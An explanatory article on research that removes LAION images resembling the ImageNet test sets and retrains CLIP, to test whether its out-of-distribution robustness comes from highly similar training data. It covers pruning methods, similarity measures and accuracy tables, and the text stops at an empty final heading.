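# Pruning LAION of Images Similar to ImageNet Test Sets to Check CLIP's Robustness

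## CLIP, LAION and the ImageNet test sets

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training neural networks to match images with text. OpenAI introduced it in 2021 and trained its own models on about 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. A CLIP model can sort images into categories without being trained to do so. It also stays unusually accurate on different kinds of images, such as sketches, paintings and objects in odd positions. Earlier image classifiers, most of which learned from labelled photographs in the ImageNet dataset, make many more mistakes on these images.

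It is less clear why CLIP does better there. The web has many sketches and paintings, so the training data may contain pictures very similar to the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed such pictures from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, and trained CLIP again from scratch. It kept most of its accuracy.

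### How CLIP learns and classifies

A CLIP model consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and text into embeddings, long lists of numbers of the same length. Because both kinds of embedding are in the same space, one can compare a picture with a sentence by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 when the two point the same way and falls towards −1 as they diverge.

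The training procedure of Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the similarity s(i, j) of every image i with every caption j. Only N of those N² combinations are true pairs. For image i the loss is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ is a number, adjusted during training, that sets how heavily near misses count. The loss is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to all the others in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption against all images, and the training averages the two. Batches are large: Mayilvahanan and colleagues used 33,600 pairs, so each image had 33,599 wrong captions to compete with. Nobody labels anything. "Dog" is not a category here, just a word that turns up in captions.

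To classify a picture, one puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the resulting sentences through the text encoder, and picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly this way. "Zero-shot" means that the model was not trained on the labelled task, but it may still have been trained on pictures like those in the test. The dispute is over whether such training explains CLIP's robustness.

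### LAION-400M and its smaller version

OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the company searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Anyone who wants to analyze the training data needs a substitute, usually LAION.

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built LAION-400M by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collecting every image with alt text, the written description a web page can attach to an image. They dropped pairs with text shorter than five characters or an image smaller than 5 KB. They then used an existing CLIP model to discard pairs whose image and text had a cosine similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. About 413 million pairs remained. They checked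 for duplicates by comparing web addresses and alt texts, not the images, so the same image on two websites could be included twice. They published links rather than image files, and by the time Mayilvahanan and colleagues downloaded the set, broken links had reduced it to 377 million images.

Training CLIP a dozen times on that many images would have been too expensive, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues first reduced the dataset with their own implementation of SemDeDup, a method that Abbas and colleagues published in 2023. SemDeDup sorts the images' embeddings into clusters with k-means (which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres), measures the distance between every two images within a cluster, and keeps one image where several lie very close together. Clustering avoids comparing all of the roughly 70 quadrillion pairs that 377 million images make. *Cosmos World Foundation Model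 Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using the same approach on clips for a set of video models, with 10,000 clusters, and removing about 30% of the clips.

The cut to LAION was larger. It removed exact copies, near copies and images with almost the same content, leaving 199,824,274 images, known as LAION-200M. The accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION-200M was within one percentage point of that of a model trained on LAION-400M on each of the six test sets below, and slightly higher on two of them.

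SemDeDup compares LAION images only with each other, not with any test set. If LAION-400M contains forty copies of a drawing that is also in a test set, SemDeDup removes thirty-nine and keeps one. LAION-200M therefore repeats such images less often than LAION-400M, but it can still contain them.

### Six tests with ImageNet's classes

ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet that researchers use most, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million labelled training photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested CLIP on six sets of images that share some or all of those classes. The table gives the size of each set and the accuracy of two models on it. One is a ResNet-101, a conventional image classifier trained on ImageNet, and the other is a ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on LAION-400M.

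| Test set | Images | Contents | ResNet-101, ImageNet (%) | CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 50,000 | ImageNet's own validation photographs | 77.21 | 62.94 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | a later repeat of the validation set, collected in nearly the same way | 65.56 | 55.14 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | black-and-white sketches of the classes | 27.58 | 49.39 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | renditions (paintings, sculptures, patterns and so on) of 200 classes | 39.81 | 73.48 |
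| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 4.47 | 21.64 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | objects from 113 shared classes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 36.63 | 43.94 |

The ResNet is 14 points more accurate than CLIP on the ordinary photographs in ImageNet-Val. Its accuracy falls by almost 50 points from ImageNet-Val to ImageNet-Sketch, while CLIP's falls by less than 14, which leaves CLIP far ahead on sketches. CLIP also leads by more than 33 points on ImageNet-R.

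Some of the other gaps deserve less weight. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a low score was expected for the similar ResNet-101. CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-Val, probably because choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. Neither point affects the comparison on ImageNet-Sketch or the size of CLIP's lead on ImageNet-R, where both models classify the same images.

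### Out of distribution for which training set?

A test set is "out of distribution" relative to a particular training set when its images differ systematically from the training images. Researchers designed ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and the others to differ from ImageNet's training set, keeping its classes but changing the style, pose, background or viewpoint. A charcoal drawing of a violin, for example, is new or nearly new to a model trained only on ImageNet.

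The styles in these test sets may well not be new to a model trained on LAION. Nobody filtered LAION by hand to keep only photographs, and drawings, logos and clip art are common on the web. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) explain in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that test sets from the ImageNet era were meant to be strictly new in style, and that web-scale training data has made that less clear-cut. Some sketches in ImageNet-Sketch even have near-duplicates in LAION-400M.

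Radford and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. They wrote that CLIP's approach relies on the hope that, with such large and varied training data, all data will be "effectively in-distribution". If so, few images are unfamiliar to CLIP, and the question of whether it can handle unfamiliar images hardly arises.

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) noted that it is unclear what counts as in-distribution for a model trained on generic web data. They instead defined robustness as the difference in accuracy between two related test sets, such as ImageNet-Val and ImageNet-Sketch. This is a sensible way to compare models, since an ideal model would do equally well on both. But the measure ignores the training set, so a model can score as highly robust either because it can handle new kinds of image or because it saw the second kind in training.

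### What researchers knew before 2023

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) did the most thorough work on the cause of CLIP's robustness, in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution (what kinds of images it contains, and in what proportions), the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what its accuracy on the standard one would predict.

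On training set size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in which randomly cutting the training data lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. To test the effect of captions, they built a dataset from ImageNet photographs that came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, recovering the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They then trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. If language made models robust, the CLIP model should have done better on the shifted test sets, but both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

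These were weak models. The best of the caption-trained ones reached 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the finding may not carry over to models as strong as OpenAI's. A second experiment helps address this doubt. Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become more robust than ImageNet models, and tried to get the same robustness with almost no language. They trained a model on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for CLIP, and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, against 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was close to CLIP's.

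The last two candidates, prompts and the contrastive loss, did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In over a hundred trials with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and mixing in random guesses would have produced the same gain. Models trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution explains nearly all of CLIP's advantage, and that captions help mainly by making a varied dataset easy to assemble.

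Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of web data matters by training CLIP models on six sources: Flickr, LAION, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-image company Shutterstock, and Conceptual Captions, a general set of captioned web images. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and the Reddit images, mostly photographs, gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2, where the distribution shift is slight, models from all six sources followed the same trend.

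When half of a 15-million-image training set came from Flickr and half from LAION, the model's robustness fell between that of a model trained only on Flickr images and that of one trained only on LAION images. Robustness shifted smoothly from one to the other as the proportions changed. Using all 30 million available images gave the same result. These models, too, were small by CLIP's standards, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) places the experiments in the low-accuracy regime.

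Larger models show the same dependence on data. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M have training sets of about the same size and score within half a point of each other on ImageNet-Val (63.38% and 62.94%). But the LAION model scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and almost 10 points lower on ImageNet-A.

So the training data matters, and its effect differs by test set. This is roughly what one would expect if a model did well on sketches because its training data had many sketches, but also if some datasets taught more general visual features than others. Fang and colleagues credited the diversity of the images, but they swapped whole datasets and never varied diversity by itself. Nguyen and colleagues likewise compared sources as they were. Both teams accounted for size, Fang and colleagues through the earlier experiments with random cuts and Nguyen and colleagues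 by holding the total at 15 million images when they mixed Flickr and LAION. But diversity, density and closeness to the test images can all change together when one dataset replaces another, and neither team separated them.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether CLIP's accuracy on the shifted test sets stems mainly from highly similar images in its training data. They count an image as highly similar if it is closer to some test image than any image in ImageNet's training set is. In the slides for their conference talk, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024) asked instead whether CLIP does well *only* because of such images. A modest amount of accuracy remaining after the images are removed is enough to refute "only", but testing "mainly" requires measuring how much accuracy is lost, and therefore some way to measure how similar two images are.

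## Similarity to training images and how well it predicts accuracy

Mayilvahanan and colleagues define the perceptual similarity of two images as the cosine similarity of their embeddings from the image encoder of a CLIP ViT-B/16+ model. The CLIP models they train and test are a different type, ViT-B/32, so the model that measures similarity is not one of those tested.

The researchers want the similarity score to reflect both what an image shows and how it looks. A charcoal drawing of a violin should score higher against another charcoal drawing of a violin than against a photograph of a violin or a charcoal drawing of a lamp. To support their choice of score, they cite earlier work which found that nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space shared content and style, and that CLIP similarity agreed well with human judgements. They also show sketches from ImageNet-Sketch next to LAION images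 at several levels of similarity, and the pairs look less alike as the score falls.

### Nearest neighbours in both directions

To compare whole datasets, they look for nearest neighbours. Let D be a training set, T a test set and s(t, x) the perceptual similarity of test image t and training image x. Each training image gets the score

s_train(x) = max s(t, x) over all t in T

which is its similarity to the closest test image. Each test image gets the score

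s_test(t) = max s(t, x) over all x in D

which is its similarity to the closest training image. The two serve different purposes. With s_train one can rank all the images in LAION by how close they come to a test set and delete from either end of the ranking. With s_test one can ask how familiar a particular test image is likely to be to a model trained on D. Suppose a LAION drawing of a guitar has a similarity of 0.9 to one sketch in the test set and 0.5 or less to all the others. Its s_train is 0.9, and the fifty thousand sketches it doesn't resemble have no effect on that.

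Mayilvahanan and colleagues count a test image as having a near-duplicate if some training image is within a distance of 0.05 of it in the embedding space. The table gives those counts, along with the share of test images whose nearest neighbour is in LAION-400M rather than ImageNet-Train.

| Test set | Images | With near-duplicates in ImageNet-Train | With near-duplicates in LAION-400M | Nearest neighbour in LAION-400M (%) |
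|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 | 16.80 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 | 38.95 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 | 97.94 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 | 87.88 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 | 47.39 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 | 63.24 |

About 3.1% of the sketches have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, and 0.04% have one in ImageNet-Train. For the photographs in ImageNet's validation set (ImageNet-Val), the figures are 0.14% for LAION-400M and 2.67% for ImageNet-Train. These differences are consistent with CLIP being more accurate than ImageNet models on the sketches and less accurate on ImageNet-Val.

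The last column needs more care because LAION-400M is almost 300 times larger than ImageNet-Train. If both were random samples from the same pool of images, the nearest neighbour would be in LAION for more than 99% of test images because of its size. So the 97.94% for ImageNet-Sketch is roughly what size alone could produce if the two sets held sketches in equal proportions. The 16.80% for ImageNet-Val is more striking, since ImageNet-Train holds the closest image for five in six validation photographs despite being smaller.

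The column also counts only which dataset has the closer image, not how much closer it is. LAION-400M has the closer image for 63% of ObjectNet, yet when Mayilvahanan and colleagues plotted the full range of similarities, they found no significant difference between the two training sets on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A or ImageNet-V2. The plots clearly differ on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, with LAION-400M closer. Removing LAION's internal duplicates changes the shares little. For LAION-200M, the deduplicated version, they are 97.45% on ImageNet-Sketch, 86.74% on ImageNet-R and 14.88% on ImageNet-Val.

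### Earlier checks for copies

Before CLIP existed, researchers worried that very large training sets contained copies of test images. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) reported that 5,536 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images had near-duplicates in JFT-300M, a set of about 300 million images. Accounting for the duplicates hardly changed the results. On one object-detection benchmark, for example, the score went from 37.8 to 37.7. For *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), researchers deleted fewer than 50,000 copies and near-copies of test images from JFT-300M and trained their largest model on the rest. Its results were close to those of a model trained on the full set.

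In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues left the original CLIP models' training data alone and split each test set into images with a copy in the training data ("Overlap") and images without one ("Clean"). The difference between accuracy on the whole test set and accuracy on the Clean part estimates how much the copies inflate the score. Deleting the copies before training would have required knowing every future test in advance, or training again for each new one.

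Radford and colleagues checked 35 datasets for overlap with CLIP's training data and found none in nine. The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%. Overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs in which 12.1% of the images had copies in the training data. A geography test had more overlap, 21.5%, but gained only 0.2 points. Radford and colleagues suggest this may be because the captions of the copied images often didn't mention where the photographs were taken, so they wouldn't have helped the model learn the locations.

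They also warned that images with copies may be easier or harder than the rest, which could hide a real benefit from copies or create a false one. On one video dataset, accuracy was about 20% lower on the overlapping images because many of them were black frames between scenes.

*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) used pHash, which computes a short fingerprint from an image's coarse light and dark pattern, to find test images whose fingerprints also occurred in LAION-400M. These made up 5.15% of ImageNet-Sketch, 3.80% of ImageNet-R and 1.02% of ImageNet. Removing them from the tests changed the accuracy of a ViT-H/14 CLIP model from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R. This is an imperfect check because the model was trained on LAION-2B, a larger set that also comes from Common Crawl but does not contain LAION-400M.

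These checks are good evidence that CLIP's scores are not due to copies of the test images in its training data. But removing a copied sketch from the test set leaves the copy in the training data, where it may have helped the model with other sketches. Also, most of the training images that resemble a test image are not copies of it, and these checks would not catch, for example, a drawing of a different violin in a similar style.

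### Accuracy rises with similarity

Mayilvahanan and colleagues grouped test images by s_test, in steps of 0.05, and computed CLIP's accuracy in each group. Accuracy rose with similarity on every ImageNet-based test set. On sketches, CLIP's accuracy was 35% for those with no close match in LAION (similarity 0.38) and up to 69% for near-copies. Accuracy also rose with similarity on two datasets unrelated to ImageNet. On CelebA, CLIP had to classify gender in photographs of celebrities, and on Waterbirds, it had to tell landbirds from waterbirds.

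The rise in accuracy from 35% to 69% is large, but few sketches have near-duplicates in LAION. If CLIP's accuracy on all 1,553 of them were 69%, leaving them out would lower its overall accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 49.4% to about 48.8%, which agrees with the small effects in the overlap checks. If similarity matters a lot, its effect must come from the tens of thousands of sketches that have fairly similar images in LAION but no near-duplicates. CLIP's 35% accuracy on the sketches least similar to anything in LAION is still higher than the 27.58% that the ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 reaches on all of ImageNet-Sketch. This comparison is only suggestive, because the ResNet might do better or worse than its average on those sketches.

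The correlation does not show that the similar training images cause the higher accuracy, because the same qualities can make an image both common on the web and easy to classify. A clean drawing of a common animal, centred on a white background, probably has many similar images on the web, but it would be easy to classify even if a model had not been trained on them. A cluttered drawing of an obscure tool has few similar images and is hard to classify anyway.

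Class frequency creates the same problem. If the web has far more pictures of dogs than of a rare kitchen implement, a dog sketch will tend to have a closer nearest neighbour in the training set, and CLIP will also have learned the word "dog" from many more captions. Accuracy would then rise with similarity even if the nearest neighbour contributed nothing. One could compare similar and dissimilar images within a class, or adjust for how well an unrelated model does on each image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead deleted the similar images from the training set and trained again, which gives better evidence.

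### Deleting 50, 100 and 150 million images

The researchers started with LAION-200M and a test set, and ranked every training image by s_train. Near-pruning deletes the images with the highest s_train, which are the closest to the test set. Far-pruning deletes those with the lowest s_train, and random pruning deletes images at random. For each method, they made training sets with 50, 100 and 150 million images removed, trained a new ViT-B/32 CLIP model on each, and measured its zero-shot accuracy. They did this once with ImageNet-Sketch as the test set and once with ImageNet-Val.

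Near-pruning lowered accuracy much faster than random pruning. Far-pruning reduced accuracy comparatively little, and accuracy stayed level until about 100 million images were removed. Since all three methods removed the same number of images, the size of the training set can't explain the differences between them.

The effect of near-pruning also depended on the test set used to select images. Near-pruning against ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R more than near-pruning against ImageNet-Val did, while pruning against ImageNet-Val lowered accuracy more on ImageNet-Val, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. So perceptual similarity reflects style to some degree. If it reflected only which object an image shows, ranking by sketches or by photographs of the same 1,000 classes should have given much the same result.

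Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the images deleted by near-pruning were useful for ImageNet-like tests in particular. Accuracy might instead have dropped because these were simply LAION's best images, clear pictures of one object with a sensible caption, and losing them would hurt a model at everything. To check, the team tested the same models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, neither of which looks anything like ImageNet. In several cases the effect reversed, with near-pruning raising accuracy and far-pruning lowering it.

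That is probably right, but zero-shot accuracy on digits is a noisy control. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* reports that a ViT-L/14 CLIP model scored 76.09% on MNIST when trained on LAION-400M and 54.10% when trained on the much larger LAION-2B. Since training on a bigger dataset from the same source can lower accuracy by 22 points, a reversal "in several cases" is weak evidence about any one cause. A control with ordinary photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes would have been more informative.

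The control also leaves open why the near images help. Deleting a quarter or more of LAION-200M, nearest first, removes images very similar to particular test images, but it must also remove a large share of all the pictures of ImageNet's objects. A model may do worse on violins because it has lost the drawings most similar to the test drawings, or because it has lost most of its violin pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that deletions on this scale are not very specific to the test set used to choose them. Their main experiment deletes far fewer images, with a limit for each test image that depends on how similar its closest ImageNet-Train image is.

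They also tried near-pruning and far-pruning on ImageNet-Train, training a ResNet-18 (a small conventional classifier) on what was left. Both kinds of pruning affected the ResNet less than CLIP, in absolute accuracy and relative to each model's starting point. This doesn't show that CLIP depends more on similar images than ImageNet models do, because the datasets differ too much. ImageNet-Train has almost no sketches, so near-pruning against ImageNet-Sketch can remove very few. Every image in ImageNet-Train also shows one of the 1,000 classes, so even its farthest images are relevant to the test, while LAION's farthest images may be unrelated to it.

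### A core set of 100 million images

The far-pruning results suggested that half of LAION-200M was of little use for these tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then far-pruned against all six test sets at once, until 100 million images remained. They released these images, which they call a core set, for further research. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of ViT-B/32 CLIP models trained on the core set and on other training sets.

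| Training set | Images | ImageNet-Val | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | Average over all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 400M | 62.94 | 49.39 | 73.48 | 43.94 | 51.09 |
| LAION-200M | 199.8M | 62.12 | 48.61 | 72.63 | 44.80 | 50.67 |
| LAION-200M, far-pruned against all six test sets | 100M | 62.80 | 49.23 | 72.30 | 43.64 | 50.71 |
| LAION-400M, far-pruned against all six test sets | 100M | 61.90 | 48.11 | 70.14 | 39.30 | 48.67 |
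| LAION-200M, far-pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 100M | 62.27 | 50.21 | 72.67 | 42.95 | 50.44 |
| LAION-200M, far-pruned against ImageNet-Val | 100M | 62.79 | 47.53 | 70.40 | 43.70 | 50.07 |
| SemDeDup | 100M | 52.19 | 41.70 | 67.05 | 39.59 | 43.70 |

CLIP trained on the best core set averages 50.71% accuracy, within half a percentage point of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, with a quarter of the images. Pruning LAION-400M gives a worse core set than pruning LAION-200M, probably because LAION-400M still contains duplicates. Far-pruning keeps every copy of an image that resembles a test image, so some of the 100 million images in the core set are duplicates.

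The core set leads SemDeDup by seven points, but it consists of the images that most resemble the test images, whereas SemDeDup uses no information about the tests. Selecting data this way mildly tailors the training set to the tests. For example, training on the 100 million images nearest to the sketches gives 50.21% on ImageNet-Sketch, which is better than training on all of LAION-400M, but slightly lower scores than LAION-400M on ImageNet-Val and ObjectNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this and do not recommend the core set as an alternative to general pruning methods. They offer it as a tool for studying which properties of the data matter.

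They also write that dissimilar images act more like noise in the training data. This holds for the six test sets, but far-pruning lowered accuracy on MNIST and SVHN in several cases, so some dissimilar images seem to help with other tasks.

### How reliable is the measure?

The results so far depend on one CLIP model's similarity scores, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee it finds every highly similar image. To test the choice of model, they also computed s_test for ImageNet-Train with a much larger ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, and compared how the two models ranked the test images. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.93 for ImageNet-Val and ImageNet-V2, 0.90 for ImageNet-R, 0.87 for ImageNet-Sketch, 0.86 for ImageNet-A and 0.80 for ObjectNet.

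These correlations are high, but the test is mild. The second encoder is another CLIP model, so the two may well miss the same similarities. The comparison covers only neighbours in ImageNet-Train, while the deletions happen in LAION. The researchers also did not repeat the deletions and retraining with the second encoder, so the correlations don't directly show how much the final accuracies would change. A 2024 study by the same group doesn't provide an independent check either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted LAION-200M into photographs and renditions with classifiers that were also built on a CLIP model, a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B.

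Radford and colleagues first tried to find copies with CLIP's own embeddings but abandoned the approach. Different objects that fit the same description, such as two soccer balls or two flowers of one species, got nearly perfect similarity scores. Some real copies scored surprisingly low, especially images with fine textures, such as fur or stripes, that had been resized with different software. The researchers instead trained a ResNet-50 to match an image with cropped, rotated, recompressed and recoloured versions of itself.

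These two kinds of error have opposite effects on the pruning study. If the measure rates two different soccer balls as nearly identical, pruning deletes more images than it has to and the retrained model faces a harder test than intended, which makes any remaining accuracy more impressive. If the measure misses a close relative of a test image, the relative stays in the training data and the retrained model benefits from an image that pruning should have removed. Radford and colleagues found both errors but give no rate for either. The first is less of an error here than it was for them, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues want images with the same content and style to count as similar even when they are not copies.

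Three teams have looked for duplicates between ImageNet's validation and training sets, and comparing their results gives some idea of how far the counts can be trusted. CLIP distance gives 1,336 validation images with a near-duplicate in the training set. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, which used image embeddings from before CLIP, reports 890. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), which included a review of the candidates, reports 269. That last count treats exact copies separately, which may explain part of the difference, but the CLIP threshold looks generous.

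On LAION-400M, CLIP distance looks like a strict test for copies. It flagged fewer test images than the pHash check on all six test sets, for instance 0.99% of ImageNet-R against 3.80%. Some of the pHash matches are mistakes, since pHash tends to confuse images with plain backgrounds, which sketches often have. Still, both methods rank the test sets in the same order, from ImageNet-Sketch with the most copies through ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Val and ImageNet-A to ObjectNet with the fewest. Because pHash is a simple fingerprint and CLIP is a neural network, their agreement makes the ranking much more reliable than any of the counts.

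In a more recent audit, few of the flagged pairs turned out to be copies. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026) searched about 30 million web images for test images, using a network that won a copy-detection contest. The search flagged 1,195 candidate pairs, and manual inspection confirmed 15 overlapping images. The approach comes from *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for building image-text datasets, which used CLIP embeddings to select ImageNet-like images but a copy detector to find copies.

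*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) warns that when images are of a uniform kind, such as scans taken from the same angle, the embeddings of different patients' scans can be as close together as those of true duplicates. The same may be true of black-and-white sketches on white paper, in which case some of the 1,553 near-duplicates in LAION-400M would be different drawings of the same thing.

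These methods all detect copies, so they can't replace a measure of broader similarity in content and style. Testing the pruning result itself would require using an encoder not trained on captions to choose which images to delete, then retraining CLIP.

Perceptual similarity also ignores captions, although CLIP learns from image-caption pairs. A LAION drawing almost identical to a test sketch of a violin teaches the model a lot if its caption is "violin, pencil drawing" and very little if the caption is a file name. The s_train score is the same in both cases, and near-pruning deletes the drawing either way. The overlap check by Radford and colleagues found a real example in its geography test, where many photographs were copied but accuracy hardly improved. Near-pruning also keeps pictures with low similarity scores, even though their captions may link the word "violin" to drawings.

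## The rule that decides which LAION images to remove

Near-pruning has no natural stopping point, so the experimenter has to choose how many images to remove. Even 50 million is far more than the close relatives of the test images. For their main experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead used ImageNet to set the stopping point. If LAION held nothing closer to the sketches than ImageNet-Train does, the sketches would by this measure be at least as far from CLIP's training data as from ImageNet's.

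### A separate limit for every test image

For a test image t, the limit is its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet-Train:

θ(t) = max s(t, x) over all x in ImageNet-Train

For each test image t, the researchers mark every image x in LAION-200M for which s(t, x) is greater than θ(t). They then delete all the marked images. The study calls a LAION image "highly similar" if it is marked for at least one test image.

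Each test image has its own limit, set by its closest image in ImageNet-Train, so a similarity of 0.7 can be too high for one test image and acceptable for another. On ImageNet-Sketch, the limits cluster around 0.65, and the ImageNet-Train images that set them are typically photographs of the same kind of object. The sketches' similarities to their closest images in LAION-400M cluster around 0.8. For a typical sketch of a violin, the rule therefore removes any LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than the closest ImageNet-Train photograph of a violin is. The removed images will often be other drawings of violins.

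The researchers state their aim through what they call the similarity gap. Write s_test(t, D) for a test image's nearest-neighbour score s_test(t) on a training set D. The similarity gap between D and a test set T is the collection of these values:

G(D, T) = { s_test(t, D) for every t in T }

Despite its name, the similarity gap is a list of similarities, not a difference between two numbers. For ImageNet-Sketch it has 50,889 entries, one per sketch. The aim is to find the largest subset of LAION whose similarity gap to the test set T equals that of ImageNet-Train for every test image. This is stricter than matching the averages or even the histograms, because two training sets could have identical histograms even if one was close to the dog sketches and the other to the violin sketches.

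The rule achieves this aim if LAION contains all of ImageNet-Train. It never deletes an ImageNet-Train image, because none is closer to t than the one that set θ(t). That image is then still in LAION after the deletions, no closer image is left, and the value for t is exactly θ(t). The subset is also the largest possible, because the rule deletes only images that exceed θ(t), and keeping any of them would make the value for t too high.

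### An invented example

In this example, the test set has three sketches of a violin, a dog and a corkscrew, with limits of 0.62, 0.71 and 0.55 respectively. The table shows how similar six LAION images are to each sketch. All the numbers are made up.

| LAION image | Violin sketch (limit 0.62) | Dog sketch (limit 0.71) | Corkscrew sketch (limit 0.55) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil drawing of a violin | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.40 | removed |
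| Ink drawing of a cello | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.38 | removed |
| Cartoon of a dog | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.29 | kept |
| Cartoon of a dog holding a corkscrew | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.57 | removed |
| Charcoal drawing of a cat | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 | kept |
| Photograph of a beach | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.12 | kept |

The rule removes the cello image solely because its similarity to the violin sketch exceeds that sketch's limit. Its low similarity to the other two sketches doesn't matter, and neither does the fact that it shows a different instrument, because the rule uses no class labels. The image of the dog with the corkscrew is most similar to the dog sketch, where it is under the limit, but it is removed because it exceeds the corkscrew sketch's lower limit. Each LAION image therefore has to be compared with every test image, not just the closest one.

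If near-pruning had to delete three of the same six images, it would delete the violin (0.88), the plain dog cartoon (0.70) and the cello (0.66), which have the highest similarity to any sketch. It would keep the dog with the corkscrew. The researchers' rule instead keeps the plain dog cartoon, because ImageNet-Train already has an image slightly closer to the dog sketch.

On the real data, ImageNet-Sketch alone requires about ten trillion comparisons, too many results to store. According to the instructions for the study's published code, in Ecosyste.ms' *clip-ood*, the scripts go through LAION in chunks and record the k most similar images for each test image. They then merge these records into one list of k candidates per test image and apply the limits to those candidates. The instructions don't include the value of k. If a sketch had more than k LAION images above its limit, any beyond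 the top k would stay in the training data unless they appeared on another sketch's list.

### Adding ImageNet-Train to LAION

LAION does not contain ImageNet-Train, but the argument for the rule assumes it does, so the researchers added all the ImageNet-Train images to LAION-200M. CLIP needs text with each image, so they captioned each added image "a photo of a {object class}", with the name of its class filled in.

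In the invented example, the closest LAION images left after the deletions have similarities of 0.34, 0.70 and 0.29 to the three sketches, below the limits of 0.62, 0.71 and 0.55. Deleting images can't raise a similarity that falls short of its limit. With 200 million images instead of six, the gaps should usually be much smaller, but some mismatch is unavoidable.

For most images in ImageNet-Val, which are ordinary photographs, the most similar training image is in ImageNet-Train rather than LAION-200M. The rule therefore removes no LAION-200M images for them, and even before pruning, LAION-200M is less similar to ImageNet-Val than ImageNet-Train is. Adding ImageNet-Train to LAION-200M closes this gap.

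Adding ImageNet-Train also changes the experiment in a way unrelated to pruning. The model now trains on nearly 1.3 million clean photographs of exactly the classes in the tests, with captions that closely resemble the text prompts used for classification. A pruned model should therefore be compared with one trained on unpruned LAION-200M plus ImageNet-Train, and the researchers trained one. They also repeated all the experiments without ImageNet-Train, where they describe the similarity gaps as only "roughly the same".

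### How many images the rule removes

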